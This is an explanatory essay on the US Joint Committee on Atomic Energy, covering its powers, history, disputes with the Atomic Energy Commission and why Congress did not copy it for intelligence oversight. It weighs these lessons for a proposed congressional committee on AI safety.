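# Legislative committees with special powers over executive control of dangerous technologies

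## Why legislatures give some committees extra powers

Legislatures oversee the executive branch mainly through committees, small groups of members who specialise in one field, question officials about it and draft laws on it. A few committees have had stronger powers: a legal right to secret information, control over an agency's spending, or a chance to stop an executive decision before it takes effect. The leading example is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (the Joint Committee), through which the US Congress oversaw nuclear weapons and nuclear power from 1946 to 1977.

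US senators now have to decide whether to copy the Joint Committee for artificial intelligence. On December 7, 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan proposed a bipartisan committee on AI safety, with members from both chambers, modeled on the Joint Committee (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Slotkin (2026) wrote the same day that it should have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry", although committees, including the Joint Committee, can only draft laws and send them to the floor. Rival plans, such as the one in the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026), would use a select committee, which a legislature creates for a particular purpose. Whether the atomic model is worth copying depends on what the Joint Committee could do, and on how much of its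 strength came from its legal powers rather than from the people involved and the circumstances of the time.

### Ordinary oversight, and where it strains

An ordinary congressional committee can hold hearings to question officials and outsiders. It can also issue a subpoena, an order to testify or hand over documents, with legal penalties for refusal.

Funding a program involves two kinds of law: an authorization, which permits the program to exist and sets its terms, and an appropriation, which provides the money. One committee in each chamber handles appropriations, and in theory Congress passes twelve spending bills a year, as the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson explains in Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Other committees write the authorizations, each in its own field.

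Finally, the Senate confirms or rejects the president's nominees for senior posts, so the senators who hear a nominee have leverage during confirmation. According to *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service history of the Joint Committee, the committee agreed to John McCone's nomination as head of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear program, only after he assured members that he would run the agency the way they wanted.

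All these tools depend on members being able to find out roughly what an agency is doing. In their 1961 study of the Joint Committee, which is the Congressional Research Service's main authority, Harold P. Green and Alan Rosenthal wrote that atomic energy was different because it involved secrecy, highly technical data, and a need for speed and flexibility. The executive also ran nearly the whole field. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the AEC the sole owner of every plant that could make enough fissionable material for a bomb. Congress's main source of information was therefore the officials it wanted to check.

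Each tool weakens under those conditions. A member who doesn't know that a plant exists can't call a hearing about it or name the documents a subpoena should demand. Spending bills come once a year, which is slow for an urgent program, and a vote on money means little if nobody can tell from the bill what the money buys. Confirmation gives leverage only when a post becomes vacant.

All of this happened with the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. According to Edmondson, officials at first diverted money that Congress had appropriated for other things, such as the Army Corps of Engineers. In 1944, afraid that Germany might be ahead, they asked congressional leaders for $800 million, who hid it in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson searched the floor debates of both chambers and found nobody who had asked about it.

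Accounts differ on how many legislators knew about the bomb project. Edmondson counts seven or eight. Green and Rosenthal describe four, the chairmen of the Appropriations and Military Affairs committees in each chamber, who in effect formed an informal joint committee. Patterson (1945), in a War Department memorandum, adds that a House appropriations subcommittee heard about the project "in a general way", in secret session, as the reason for some large funding requests. The counts may differ because some legislators knew about the bomb while others only approved money for an unnamed project.

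For a long time, members of Congress who had not been briefed on the Manhattan Project could not get answers about it. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who paid for his own trips to inspect military sites for waste, asked repeatedly to see the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Officials kept refusing without giving a reason, but eventually relented. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* recounts that Harry Truman, then a senator, also had questions about the project's expenses but dropped them when Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to. Even members who were briefed could not always judge what they heard. Senator Elmer Thomas, one of the few whom officials briefed, later wrote that he had never come across the word "fission" before that meeting.

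### The three special powers

Special oversight powers go beyond the ordinary tools of hearings, reports and subpoenas. There are three kinds, and each makes up for a different weakness in those tools.

**Guaranteed information.** The law requires an agency to inform the committee without being asked. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep Congress's Joint Committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. A committee has to know what to ask for when it issues a subpoena, but an agency with a standing duty to inform breaks the law if it keeps quiet. "Currently" matters as much as "fully" because a committee that hears of a decision while it is still pending can try to change it.

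Some committees have a hold on spending because the agency can't start or continue a program until Congress passes an authorization that the committee has drafted. The authorization expires after a set time, usually a year. The AEC at first had a permanent authorization instead, under Section 19 of the 1946 Act, for "such sums as may be necessary and appropriate". The Joint Committee therefore had no regular bill to bargain over, and the appropriations committees kept the yearly leverage.

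**Advance review** requires the executive to disclose a planned action before carrying it out. In its weaker form, called report-and-wait, the executive must then wait for a fixed period. For example, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission could not license an industrial or commercial use of atomic energy until a report on that use had been before Congress for ninety days of session. Members could object or bargain during that time, but to block the licence they had to pass a new law, which the president could veto. The stronger form is the legislative veto, which lets one or both chambers, or a single committee, cancel an executive action without passing a law. The Supreme Court held vetoes by one or both chambers unconstitutional in 1983, so anyone copying the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy today must find a lawful substitute for them.

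The Joint Committee had only the first of the three when it began work. The ninety-day reports went to Congress as a whole, and Congress did not give the committee its own advance review or its hold on spending until the 1950s. The Congressional Research Service stresses to anyone considering a similar committee that nobody set out in 1946 to create one of the most powerful committees in congressional history.

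All three powers bind executive agencies. In 1946 that covered most of the nuclear field, because the government owned it, but Slotkin wants a committee to oversee an AI industry made up of companies. If the powers were copied unchanged, they would apply to the agencies that deal with AI companies and would affect the companies only through those agencies.

### How Congress created the Joint Committee, 1945 to 1946

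On September 6, 1945, a month after the bombing of Hiroshima, two senators introduced the first measures on atomic energy. Brien McMahon, a first-term Connecticut Democrat, offered a bill to create a board of executive officials, and hardly anyone noticed it. Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, offered a concurrent resolution to set up a joint committee to study the subject. Both chambers must pass a concurrent resolution, but it does not go to the president or become law. The Senate adopted Vandenberg's resolution without debate. Truman's allies in the House let it die because they preferred to keep atomic energy with the existing standing committees (permanent committees of a single chamber), which Democrats controlled.

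The administration's own plan was a bill, drafted in the War Department, to create a powerful commission that would keep atomic energy under military influence. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in early October. The department counted on its good relations with the Military Affairs committees of both chambers to get the bill through quickly, so the choice of committee was part of the fight over who would control atomic energy from the beginning. The House sent the May-Johnson bill straight to Military Affairs, but several senators objected that doing the same would mark atomic energy as purely a weapon.

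With Vandenberg's support, McMahon persuaded the Senate to create a Special Committee on Atomic Energy on October 22. He then became its chair, despite opposition from senators who backed the May-Johnson bill and wanted to choose the chair by seniority. The committee could write legislation, which was unusual for a temporary committee. Senators rejected a proposal for eighteen members and settled on eleven. Vandenberg had argued that a large committee would scatter responsibility, and that the military would more readily trust a small one with secrets. Both arguments later influenced the size of the Joint Committee.

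Meanwhile the May-Johnson bill lost its backers. According to a Department of Energy site history, many scientists at Oak Ridge and elsewhere opposed it because it kept research under military control, and they wanted to exchange findings freely again. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how they became political activists over the bill. Truman also withdrew his support. The Congressional Research Service says he did so because the bill would have made it very hard for a president to remove the commissioners. On December 20 McMahon introduced a replacement that put a civilian agency in charge, let the president remove the agency's members, and gave a joint committee of Congress oversight of the agency.

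Both chambers then approved that joint committee almost without discussing it. When the Senate passed the bill on June 1, 1946, members talked mostly about patents and commercial uses. In the House, on July 20, members worried about private enterprise and whether a civilian commission could keep secrets, and did not discuss the joint committee. The closest thing to a rationale is a long written explanation in the *Congressional Record*, in which McMahon argued that Congress needed "the means of watching over" the AEC so that Congress could adjust the law as circumstances changed.

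The Congressional Research Service suggests that members accepted so unusual a committee easily because they were uneasy about the AEC and wanted something strong to check it. Representative Clare Boothe Luce spoke of the "vast dictatorial domestic powers" that the bill conferred. This explanation is plausible but a guess, because members left almost no record of their views on the committee. Green and Rosenthal raise the possibility that the drafters just made a wartime practice official, since confiding in a few senior members had worked during the war and had kept the secret.

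Truman signed the Act on August 1, 1946. It gave the Joint Committee nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to the same party. The limited debate before passage left some procedural questions open. Green and Rosenthal found no sign that Congress had considered which chamber would supply the chair, or how a joint body would handle nominations, on which only senators vote. It also seems to have been unsettled how the committee's bills would reach the House and Senate floors.

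### From passive to dominant

Green and Rosenthal's study, which ends in 1960, divides the Joint Committee's record into periods. The committee was fairly passive from 1947 through most of 1949. In late 1949 it began to take the lead, pressing a "willing but cautious" AEC to expand its programs. From 1955 to 1958 it was in open conflict with the executive, as it pushed for faster civilian nuclear power and claimed an influence over policy that officials thought improper. From 1958 to 1960 it dominated with little resistance. Congress abolished it in 1977. The change in late 1949 is the most telling for anyone designing a new committee, because the committee's behavior changed considerably while the AEC's duty to inform it stayed the same. The later changes are harder to interpret, since by 1955 Congress had also given the committee new powers.

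### Two kinds of accountability

People who want a strong committee usually say they want accountability, which can mean two things. The first is the executive's accountability to the legislature, which requires officials to explain what they are doing to people who can make them change course. The second is the committee's own accountability to its chamber and the public, which depends on whether other members can find out what the committee has agreed to and overrule it, and whether voters can learn enough to object.

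A committee can hold the executive to account without being accountable to the rest of the legislature. Green and Rosenthal judged that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy probably had more influence over the executive than any earlier committee, but was largely free of control by Congress. They found that the committee and officials settled many important questions by negotiation instead of in public debate. Secrecy puts the two kinds of accountability in conflict, because an agency will tell more to eighteen members who keep the information secret, but the rest of Congress then has to trust those members.

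The 1946 Act required the Joint Committee's members to report to their own chambers, but only "from time to time". Congress did not pass a bill setting a timetable until 1974. *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974), an Office of Management and Budget memorandum advising President Ford on the bill, describes the bill's purpose as requiring the members to report to both chambers every year. The bill's sponsor, Senator Stuart Symington, sat on the Joint Committee.

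## Choosing the committee's form, jurisdiction, members and staff

### Statute or resolution

A statute had created the Joint Committee, so only another statute could change its duties. Congress therefore needed a law in 1974 to require yearly reports from the committee, even though the Office of Management and Budget regarded the reports as internal congressional business that did not affect the executive branch.

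That rigidity also protected the committee. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice* (2017), a guide to the chamber's rules, neither chamber can expand or reduce a statutory joint committee's duties on its own. A joint committee created by concurrent resolution is less secure, because a later Congress has to re-establish it. The statute also gave legal force to the AEC's duty to inform the committee. A 1975 memorandum quoted by the Congressional Research Service argues that the AEC might have ignored the same words in a resolution, but acknowledges that others saw little practical difference.

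The House could not change the Joint Committee's duties by itself, but it could give another committee overlapping ones. In October 1974 it changed its rules so that its Interior Committee would also review non-military nuclear energy. Abolishing the Joint Committee in 1977 required another law. Under *42 USC 2258*, any surviving reference to it now means whichever ordinary committees cover the subject.

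Designers who want to set up a committee quickly may still prefer a concurrent resolution because it avoids the risk of a presidential veto (Halchin and Kaiser 2012, *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*). Congress can create a committee by resolution, but it needs a statute to legally require agencies to inform that committee. It used both for its intelligence committees. The Senate created its committee by resolution in 1976 and the House in 1977, and separate statutes then required agencies to report to them (Belfer Center, *Congressional Oversight*).

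### One chamber or both, and the power to report bills

Most joint committees can only study a subject and give advice. The Joint Committee could also report bills (send them to the floor for a vote). The Congressional Research Service calls it the only permanent joint committee in modern times with that power. For a yearly authorization, the chair and the ranking member usually introduced the administration's proposal as a courtesy. After hearings, the committee wrote a new bill with its own changes and sent identical reports to the House and the Senate.

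This saved a stage of lawmaking. Normally a House committee and a Senate committee write different bills, and a conference committee, a temporary group from both chambers, works out a compromise. The Joint Committee's members settled their differences before either chamber voted. Only four of its yearly authorization bills ever went to conference, and the negotiators for those came from the Joint Committee. Members who lost an argument in committee had little chance of winning it later.

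Green and Rosenthal observed that the House and Senate had only one legislative product to consider from the start, when they would usually have had two or more to compare. Halchin and Kaiser add that two committees bring different constituencies and election schedules to the same question. If a single committee becomes too friendly with the agency it oversees, there is no second committee to compensate.

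A joint committee can't do all of its work jointly. Only senators vote on nominations, so the Joint Committee's Senate members held the confirmation hearings for AEC commissioners. This arrangement settled one of the questions Congress had left open in 1946.

Joint committees have a poor reputation in Congress. Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*, a 2004 news story, reported that the surviving ones played virtually no part in legislation, and quoted a senior Republican Senate aide who said that nobody wanted to serve on them. Those committees cannot report bills, so their reputation suggests that a joint committee without that power will struggle to attract members, but it is only weak evidence against a joint committee that has it.

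The Joint Committee often settled questions with officials by negotiation, and its power to report bills probably mattered even then. Officials probably listened partly because the committee's members would write the next atomic energy bill.

### Exclusive or shared jurisdiction

The 1946 Act gave the Joint Committee jurisdiction over every bill that related primarily to the AEC or to the development, use or control of atomic energy. For most of the Joint Committee's existence, only the appropriations committees also had authority over atomic energy, so an official who disliked the Joint Committee's position could not take the matter to a friendlier committee.

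The Joint Committee's relations with the appropriators varied by chamber. From 1951, Senate rules let up to three of its senators sit with the Appropriations Committee when it considered atomic energy funding. House members of the Joint Committee repeatedly asked for the same arrangement but never got it. Observers said the House appropriators considered the Joint Committee an "irresponsible newcomer".

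Exclusive jurisdiction is easiest to defend when a subject has clear boundaries. Atomic energy had them in 1946, when it was mostly one secret government program. Halchin and Kaiser list the later spread of nuclear power into other committees' fields as one cause of the Joint Committee's end. Intelligence has never had clear boundaries, because the military, the Justice Department and other departments all run intelligence units. The two intelligence committees have sole authority over the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence, but share authority over most of the rest with other committees. *IC21*, a 1996 House Intelligence Committee staff study, described oversight of intelligence as "neither unified nor clearly delineated".

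### Party balance and voting

Neither party could have more than five members from each chamber on the Joint Committee, so a party that controlled both chambers had ten seats and the other party had eight. A motion needed ten votes, a majority of all eighteen members. The majority party therefore needed support from the minority if even one of its own members dissented.

Members from both chambers voted together, whereas a conference committee needs a majority of each chamber's delegation. Nine representatives and one senator could in principle have outvoted the other eight senators. This made deadlock between the chambers less likely, but a bill could also reach the Senate floor with almost no support from the senators who had studied it.

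The formula produces a nine-to-nine tie if different parties control the House and the Senate, because each party then gets five seats from one chamber and four from the other. The Congressional Research Service notes that the chambers were never split this way between 1946 and 1977, so this case was never tested. Legislators who copy the formula for an AI committee should decide in advance what happens in a tie.

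The Senate and House intelligence committees handle party balance differently. The Senate committee has always given the majority one more seat than the minority, and its vice chair, who presides when the chair is away, must come from the minority. The House committee began in 1977 with nine majority and four minority members, and by 2012 it had twelve and eight.

### Length of service and choice of members

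Members could stay on the Joint Committee indefinitely. Senators could join without giving up another assignment, because the Joint Committee did not count toward the Senate's limits on committee assignments. Green and Rosenthal thought this "extra" status gave congressional leaders a wide choice of recruits. Leaders tended to pick senior members, and by custom they included people from different regions and from the committees on armed services and foreign relations. Turnover was low. Chet Holifield of California and Melvin Price of Illinois both joined in 1946 and were still members in the 1960s.

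Long service let members learn a technical subject, but it also kept that knowledge within a small group. At least one early proposal would have rotated members so that more of Congress would understand the atomic program. The intelligence committees initially limited members' service, usually to six or eight years. The Joint Committee had open-ended membership but still became less attractive to members over time. By the end, according to Halchin and Kaiser, six of its eighteen seats were vacant.

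Senators chaired the Joint Committee until 1953, except for a period after McMahon died in 1952, when a representative filled in. After that, the chair alternated between the chambers with each new Congress. Critics of joint committees object that this rotation removes an experienced chair every two years. The Joint Committee reduced the problem by keeping the same members. Senator Clinton Anderson, for example, served as chair, then vice chair, then chair again.

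### Staff

The Joint Committee usually employed about 20 people. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 limited standing committees other than Appropriations to four professionals and six clerks each, so two ordinary committees, one in each chamber, could have employed 20 people between them. The Joint Committee's advantage was that its staff worked in one office, where nobody had to duplicate the work of a counterpart in the other chamber.

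The Joint Committee could set staff salaries and hire consultants and technicians. These powers probably mattered more than the size of its staff in a field where few people understood the science. Senior members of both parties from each chamber approved professional appointments. The staff worked for the whole committee, in loose groups for military, civilian and legal matters.

The law let the committee borrow people and facilities from the AEC as well. This gave it expertise quickly, but from the agency it was supposed to check. Power Magazine reports that committee staff often moved to jobs at the AEC, where their connections to the committee gave them unusual influence, and that people also moved from the AEC to the committee. A new committee could reduce this risk by paying for its own technical experts and limiting how soon they can join an organization they have overseen.

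### One strong committee or several

The most common argument for a single committee is that responsibility gets lost when many people share it. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, modeled this mathematically. Two legislative committees oversee one agency, which carries out a project that both of them want. The committees can see what the project costs but not how much of that cost the agency could have avoided. Either committee can pay for an audit that may reveal this, and both learn whatever it finds.

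Suppose that the information from a fully reliable audit is worth 5 to each of two committees, that whichever committee does the audit also gains 1 in publicity, and that the audit costs 8. The audit is worth doing, because the committees would together gain 11. But a committee acting alone would spend 8 to gain 6, so each leaves the audit to the other and it doesn't get done. If the cost fell below 6, one of them would do it.

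The committees in this model agree about what the agency should do, so the failure comes only from dividing the work. Two obvious remedies, making audits more reliable and having committees care more about oversight, widen the range of costs at which the committees do too little, because each gains more from the other's efforts. Better audits sometimes even leave the committees worse off overall, because one stops auditing when a second audit would still be worthwhile. A merged committee would count all the benefits and avoid the problem.

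In Gailmard's model, two committees sometimes do exactly as much oversight as one merged committee would, depending on the resources oversight requires. His finding that divided oversight can fail also depends on committees sharing everything they find, which is doubtful when the findings are secret. The merged committee in the model also keeps the two committees' goals, so the model leaves out the possibility that it comes to serve the agency.

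In *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) looked for evidence in a survey of US federal executives. They approached 6,690 people who ran programs in 2007 and 2008, and 2,225 (33 percent), from 128 agencies, answered at least in part. The executives rated how much influence the White House and congressional committees had over their agency's policy. The researchers subtracted the committees' rating from the White House's to get a scale from −4 (Congress dominates completely) to +4 (the White House does). They also asked how many committees actively oversaw the agency, in bands from none, one or two, and three or four up to nine or more.

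The more committees oversaw an agency, the more influence its executives attributed to the White House relative to Congress. Across agencies, moving up one band in the number of committees went with a shift of 0.22 toward the White House, nearly a third of a standard deviation. Among executives in the same agency, the shift was only 0.07 to 0.09. The result across agencies held after the researchers controlled for the range of an agency's work, its political leanings and its importance to President Bush's agenda.

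This evidence consists of perceptions from a single Congress in which Democrats faced a Republican president. The same factors that lead many committees to oversee an agency may also independently strengthen the White House. Clinton and colleagues argue this is unlikely to explain the result, since chamber rules fix committees' jurisdictions in the short run and growing White House involvement did not predict more oversight. They could not establish whether Congress lost influence because its committees disagreed or because coordination took too much effort, though their tentative tests pointed toward coordination.

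A more basic limit of the survey is that it provides almost no evidence on whether a joint committee would do better than a strong committee in each chamber. Every agency answers to at least four committees, because each chamber has one for authorizations and one for appropriations. Merging the two authorizing committees would reduce the number from four to three, and both numbers fall in the same band in the survey. The results are a reason to avoid having many overseers, as with the 108 committees and subcommittees that had jurisdiction over the Department of Homeland Security.

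In *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, Gibson (2017) applies the theoretical case against many overseers to the intelligence agencies, but offers no new statistical test. Gibson argues that overseers neglect their duties when there are too many of them, and that agencies "forum shop" for the overseer most likely to agree.

Some scholars in the literature that Clinton and colleagues review defend duplication among committees. They argue that independent committees are more likely to catch wrongdoing, because each has its own sources and looks at different parts of an agency's work. The executive has sometimes preferred fewer overseers. Halchin and Kaiser note that in 1980, at the executive's request, Congress cut the number of committees that received reports on covert action from eight to two. Informing fewer committees protects secrets, but it also leaves fewer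 people who might object.

This evidence gives fairly good support for limiting the number of committees, but much weaker support for having only one.

### Why Congress did not copy the model for intelligence

Members of Congress have proposed a joint committee on intelligence since 1948. In the early 1950s Senator Mike Mansfield cited the atomic committee as the model, and the Central Intelligence Agency prepared a rebuttal. The CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, a set of notes from about 1954, argues from the separation of powers that control of an executive agency belongs to the executive and that a congressional committee exists mainly to prepare legislation. By that standard, a joint committee on intelligence would have had little to do. The CIA had needed less than one law a year, which the Armed Services committees could easily handle, while members had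 introduced more than 20 atomic energy bills in the previous Congress alone.

The notes also mention the danger of leaks. Members of the Joint Committee had just given newspapers details about the hydrogen bomb, and the CIA imagined members of an intelligence committee announcing that the United States had an agent in Moscow.

The argument about workload is the weakest. The CIA objected that a joint committee's staff would have nothing left to do except continually review the agency's plans and operations, but oversight consists of that kind of review. Secrecy was a fairer concern, although Halchin and Kaiser list the Joint Committee's good record of keeping secrets among the reasons people give for copying it.

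Congress left intelligence to its existing committees until the 1970s, when investigations led by Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike found that agencies had spied on American citizens. Each chamber then created a separate intelligence committee.

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission revived the idea of a joint committee. It called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and proposed that Congress either create a joint committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or give one committee in each chamber power over both authorizations and appropriations. Either way, the commission wanted perhaps seven or nine members from each chamber, with no fixed terms and a nonpartisan staff. The majority party would have at most one more seat than the minority. Some members would also sit on other committees with an interest in intelligence, including the defense appropriations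 subcommittee.

Congress adopted neither alternative. Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill that would have stopped Congress from adjourning until each chamber had chosen one of the two. Instead, on October 9, 2004, the Senate passed a resolution that cut its intelligence committee from 17 members to 15 and removed some restrictions on service. Control of appropriations did not change. The Appropriations Committee opposed a plan for a separate Senate appropriations subcommittee on intelligence, and Halchin and Kaiser described the plan as dormant in 2012.

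As a compromise, the House created a Select Intelligence Oversight Panel within its Appropriations Committee in 2007, with members from that committee and the intelligence committee. The panel could study intelligence spending and make recommendations, but the appropriations subcommittees still wrote the bills. When Nancy Pelosi announced the plan as incoming Speaker, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, objected that neither she nor the 9/11 Commission had explained why one committee would do better than two, and called the history of the Joint Committee "catastrophic". In 2011 the House replaced the panel with a looser arrangement in which three members of the Appropriations Committee took part in the intelligence committee's briefings and hearings.

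All these changes left the appropriations committees in charge of the money. The 9/11 Commission had warned that few things in Washington are harder to change than committee jurisdictions, which members value almost as much as the maps of their districts. In 1946 atomic energy was a new field, so Congress could give it to a new committee without taking much from the old ones. By 2004 other committees already had a stake in almost every part of intelligence. A group led by the commission's former chairs reported in 2011 that oversight was still dysfunctional.

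The table compares the main forms by the powers each can carry.

| Form | Example | Can it report bills? | Can agencies have a legal duty to inform it or wait for it? | Hold on spending | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint committee created by statute | Joint Committee, 1946 to 1977 | Yes, to both chambers | Yes, in the same statute | Authorizations only | Congress, by a new law |
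| Joint committee created by concurrent resolution | Vandenberg's 1945 proposal | Only if both chambers allow it | Yes, but only through a separate law | Authorizations, if it can report bills | Both chambers; a later Congress must renew it |
| Separate committee in each chamber | Intelligence committees, since 1976 and 1977 | Yes, each to its own chamber | Yes, through separate laws | Authorizations only | Each chamber, for its own committee |
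| Separate committees with combined money powers | 9/11 Commission's second option, never adopted | Yes, each to its own chamber | Yes, through separate laws | Authorizations and appropriations | Each chamber, for its own committee |
| Advisory panel inside an appropriations committee | House panel, 2007 to 2011 | No | Yes, but only through a separate law | Recommendations only | The chamber that created it |

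## Guaranteeing the committee information

The value of a committee's legal right to information depends on how the statute is worded. Drafters must decide who owes the information, what subjects it covers, whether it must arrive before or after a decision, who may see it, and what happens to an official who withholds it. For atomic energy, Congress dealt with most of these questions in a few sentences but hardly addressed the consequences of withholding information.

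### The wording of 1946 and 1954

Section 15(b) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the AEC to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed" of its own activities. This duty applied only to the AEC and not to the armed services, although another clause authorized the committee to use information from any department. The rest of Congress was entitled only to a report from the AEC every January and July.

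Two of the words were vague. A reactor under construction was plainly one of the AEC's "activities", but the Act left unclear whether the word also covered a proposal that the commissioners were still debating. The Act also set no deadline for "currently".

*Public Law 703* (U.S. Congress, 1954) widened the duty, requiring the AEC to report on "all" its activities and the Defense Department to keep the committee fully and currently informed about everything it did with atomic energy. Every other agency had to provide any information on its atomic work that the committee requested, but this requirement, like a subpoena, helps only if the committee knows what to ask for.

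The new law still set no deadline, but the report that accompanied the bill in the House said Congress wanted the committee informed "while matters are pending, rather than after action has been taken". The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that gives the executive branch legal advice, quoted this passage in its memorandum *Assertion of Executive Privilege by the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1956). However, a committee report is only evidence of what Congress meant, and Congress never put this wording into the law.

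The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (Public Law 703) also let the Joint Committee classify information that originated within the committee, using the executive branch's standards. The committee owned its records and decided how to guard them, and it could allow members and staff to carry firearms on official business. The Congressional Research Service counts the classification power among the sources of the committee's strength, because it kept such material away from other committees. For anyone designing a similar committee, the power has a more practical appeal, since it lets the committee write a frank secret report without asking the agency it oversees to classify it.

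Neither Act set a specific penalty for failing to inform the committee. Both had a general clause that punished willful violations with a fine of up to $5,000 or two years in prison, but it is unclear whether that clause covered the duty to inform. Under the 1954 Act only the Attorney General could bring a case, so the executive would have had to prosecute one of its own officials for keeping a secret that the president might have wanted kept. The committee could also issue subpoenas, with the usual penalties for defying them. In practice it had to rely mostly on political pressure, which could be slow and erratic, as it was in the 1950s.

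### Strauss and Anderson

Lewis Strauss became chairman of the AEC in 1953 and also served as President Eisenhower's adviser on atomic energy. As chairman, he had a legal duty to keep the Joint Committee informed, but his role as adviser depended on the president being able to speak to him in confidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, Strauss kept some information from the committee because he thought disclosing it would compromise his confidential advice to Eisenhower. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, who chaired the committee in 1955 and 1956, believed that Congress should take part in the executive's work and led the opposition to Strauss.

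The fullest statement of the legal case for Strauss came from a dispute with a different committee. In December 1955 a Senate antitrust subcommittee was investigating the Dixon-Yates contract, under which a private company would have built a power plant in the territory of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer. The AEC had negotiated the contract, then dropped it over a possible conflict of interest. Senators asked Strauss about any conversations he'd had about it with the president or White House aides. He refused to answer and wrote to the Attorney General about the dispute.

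The Office of Legal Counsel backed him a month later. It pointed out that the AEC owed its duty to the Joint Committee, and this was a Judiciary subcommittee. That would have been enough to settle the matter, but the office also argued that even the Joint Committee was entitled to hear only about actions the AEC took as a body. In its view, the duty did not cover what individual commissioners did, their conversations with each other or their staff, or talks with the president. The office added that a law requiring all that might well have been unconstitutional.

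This reading is hard to reconcile with the House report, which the office quoted in the same memorandum. A pending matter consists largely of drafts, arguments and conversations, so a committee that is told only about collective action will usually learn of the matter late. The office's argument about the president's need for candid advice was stronger, but the office was an interested party, and it conceded that no court had ruled on whether the executive could withhold information from a congressional investigation. The Federation of American Scientists' newsletter *Strauss Confirmation* (1959) reported that the question was still open.

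Under a narrow reading, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could tell the Joint Committee about a plan without disclosing that a commissioner opposed it. Minutes of an AEC meeting in April 1958 show how this could happen. The commissioners were discussing a letter to the committee about a plan not to announce smaller nuclear tests publicly. Commissioner Graham thought the AEC should announce every test and wanted the committee to know his view. The general manager had commented that such letters did not normally mention commissioners' separate views. Another official thought the committee should hear the reasons for the plan, but not in the letter.

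By then Strauss and Anderson were barely on speaking terms. Time's *The Strauss Affair* dates the final break to early 1956, when Strauss told newspaper executives in New Mexico, Anderson's home state, that people who complained about AEC secrecy had "a limited understanding of what is involved". Anderson took this personally and replied that if his understanding was limited, it was because Strauss held back information. Time reported that Strauss also annoyed Anderson by sometimes giving nuclear news to the press before the committee had heard it.

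Strauss did not seek another term at the AEC in 1958. Eisenhower then appointed him Secretary of Commerce during a Senate recess, so the Senate still had to confirm him. Anderson was not on the committee that held the hearings, but he appeared before it with a 42-page attack whose central charge was that Strauss had withheld information from Congress.

The AEC chose one of its officials, Dwight Ink, to supply facts to both men. Ink recalls in his draft memoir, *The Ugliest Senate Confirmation* (2005), that many of their requests concerned how long after an event the Joint Committee learned of it. Often there was no clear answer. Anderson expected to hear about policies well before they were final, but even the committee's members disagreed about how early the duty to inform them began. They also had no agreed test of what counted as informing the committee.

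Ink thought that Strauss had kept the committee less well informed than his successor did, but that some of Anderson's charges were false. Anderson quoted a former chairman, Sterling Cole, as saying that for the first time in its history the committee had needed a formal resolution to get information from the AEC. Cole wrote back that the AEC had withheld the information by a split vote, and that Strauss had voted to hand it over. The committee's complaint was sound, but Anderson was wrong to blame Strauss for the AEC's decision.

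The Senate rejected Strauss on June 19, 1959, by 49 votes to 46, according to Time's *Sharp Image*. The U.S. Senate's *Cabinet Nomination Defeated* records this as the only formal rejection of a cabinet nominee between 1925 and 1989. The vote does not prove that officials are punished for withholding information, because it was heavily partisan and concerned a different job. Strauss also denied at the hearings that he had asked the AEC about a hostile witness, though he had telephoned Ink the evening before, and many people thought this denial ended his chances. A penalty that comes after the official has left, and depends on how he comes across as a witness, is a weak deterrent.

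John McCone, who followed Strauss at the AEC, worked under the same statute and had little trouble with it. He involved committee members early, and they stopped feeling that they had to dig for facts. Ink believed that this strengthened the executive, because the AEC regained the initiative and won the committee's support more often. That may be true of the AEC, but it is less obviously true of the president, since a scholar cited by the Congressional Research Service found that McCone sided with the committee even against the president's budget policies.

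A new statute could remove some of the ambiguity that Strauss and Anderson fought over, though it can't make officials cooperative. It could bar the head of the agency from also serving as a confidential presidential adviser on the same subject. It could also specify when the duty to inform the committee begins, such as the day a proposal goes to the agency's head for decision, and require the notice to include any written dissent. The committee would probably still have no access to private conversations with the president.

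### What other legislators lost

When Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri joined the Joint Committee in 1971, he had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years and was a senior member of Foreign Relations. Yet the military had refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where American nuclear weapons were stationed overseas. According to a 1973 *New York Times* story quoted by the Congressional Research Service, he sought a seat on the Joint Committee because of this secrecy. He learned how many atomic weapons the military had, where they were, and how the Pentagon bought them only after he joined.

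The right to information worked in that the Joint Committee knew these things, but it also helps explain why hardly anyone else in Congress did. Officials who had told the committee's eighteen members could reasonably say that they had told Congress, and the law gave them no similar duty to inform any other committee. The 1946 and 1954 provisions made it easy for the Pentagon to refuse to brief the Foreign Relations Committee, though they did not forbid such briefings.

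The guarantee reduced the executive's information advantage over Congress, but it gave the Joint Committee's eighteen members a similar advantage over the other five hundred or so. Those shut out needed the information for their own work. The Foreign Relations Committee handled treaties, and the Armed Services Committee was responsible for the forces that carried the weapons. Their members could either trust the Joint Committee's judgment or, like Symington, try to join it.

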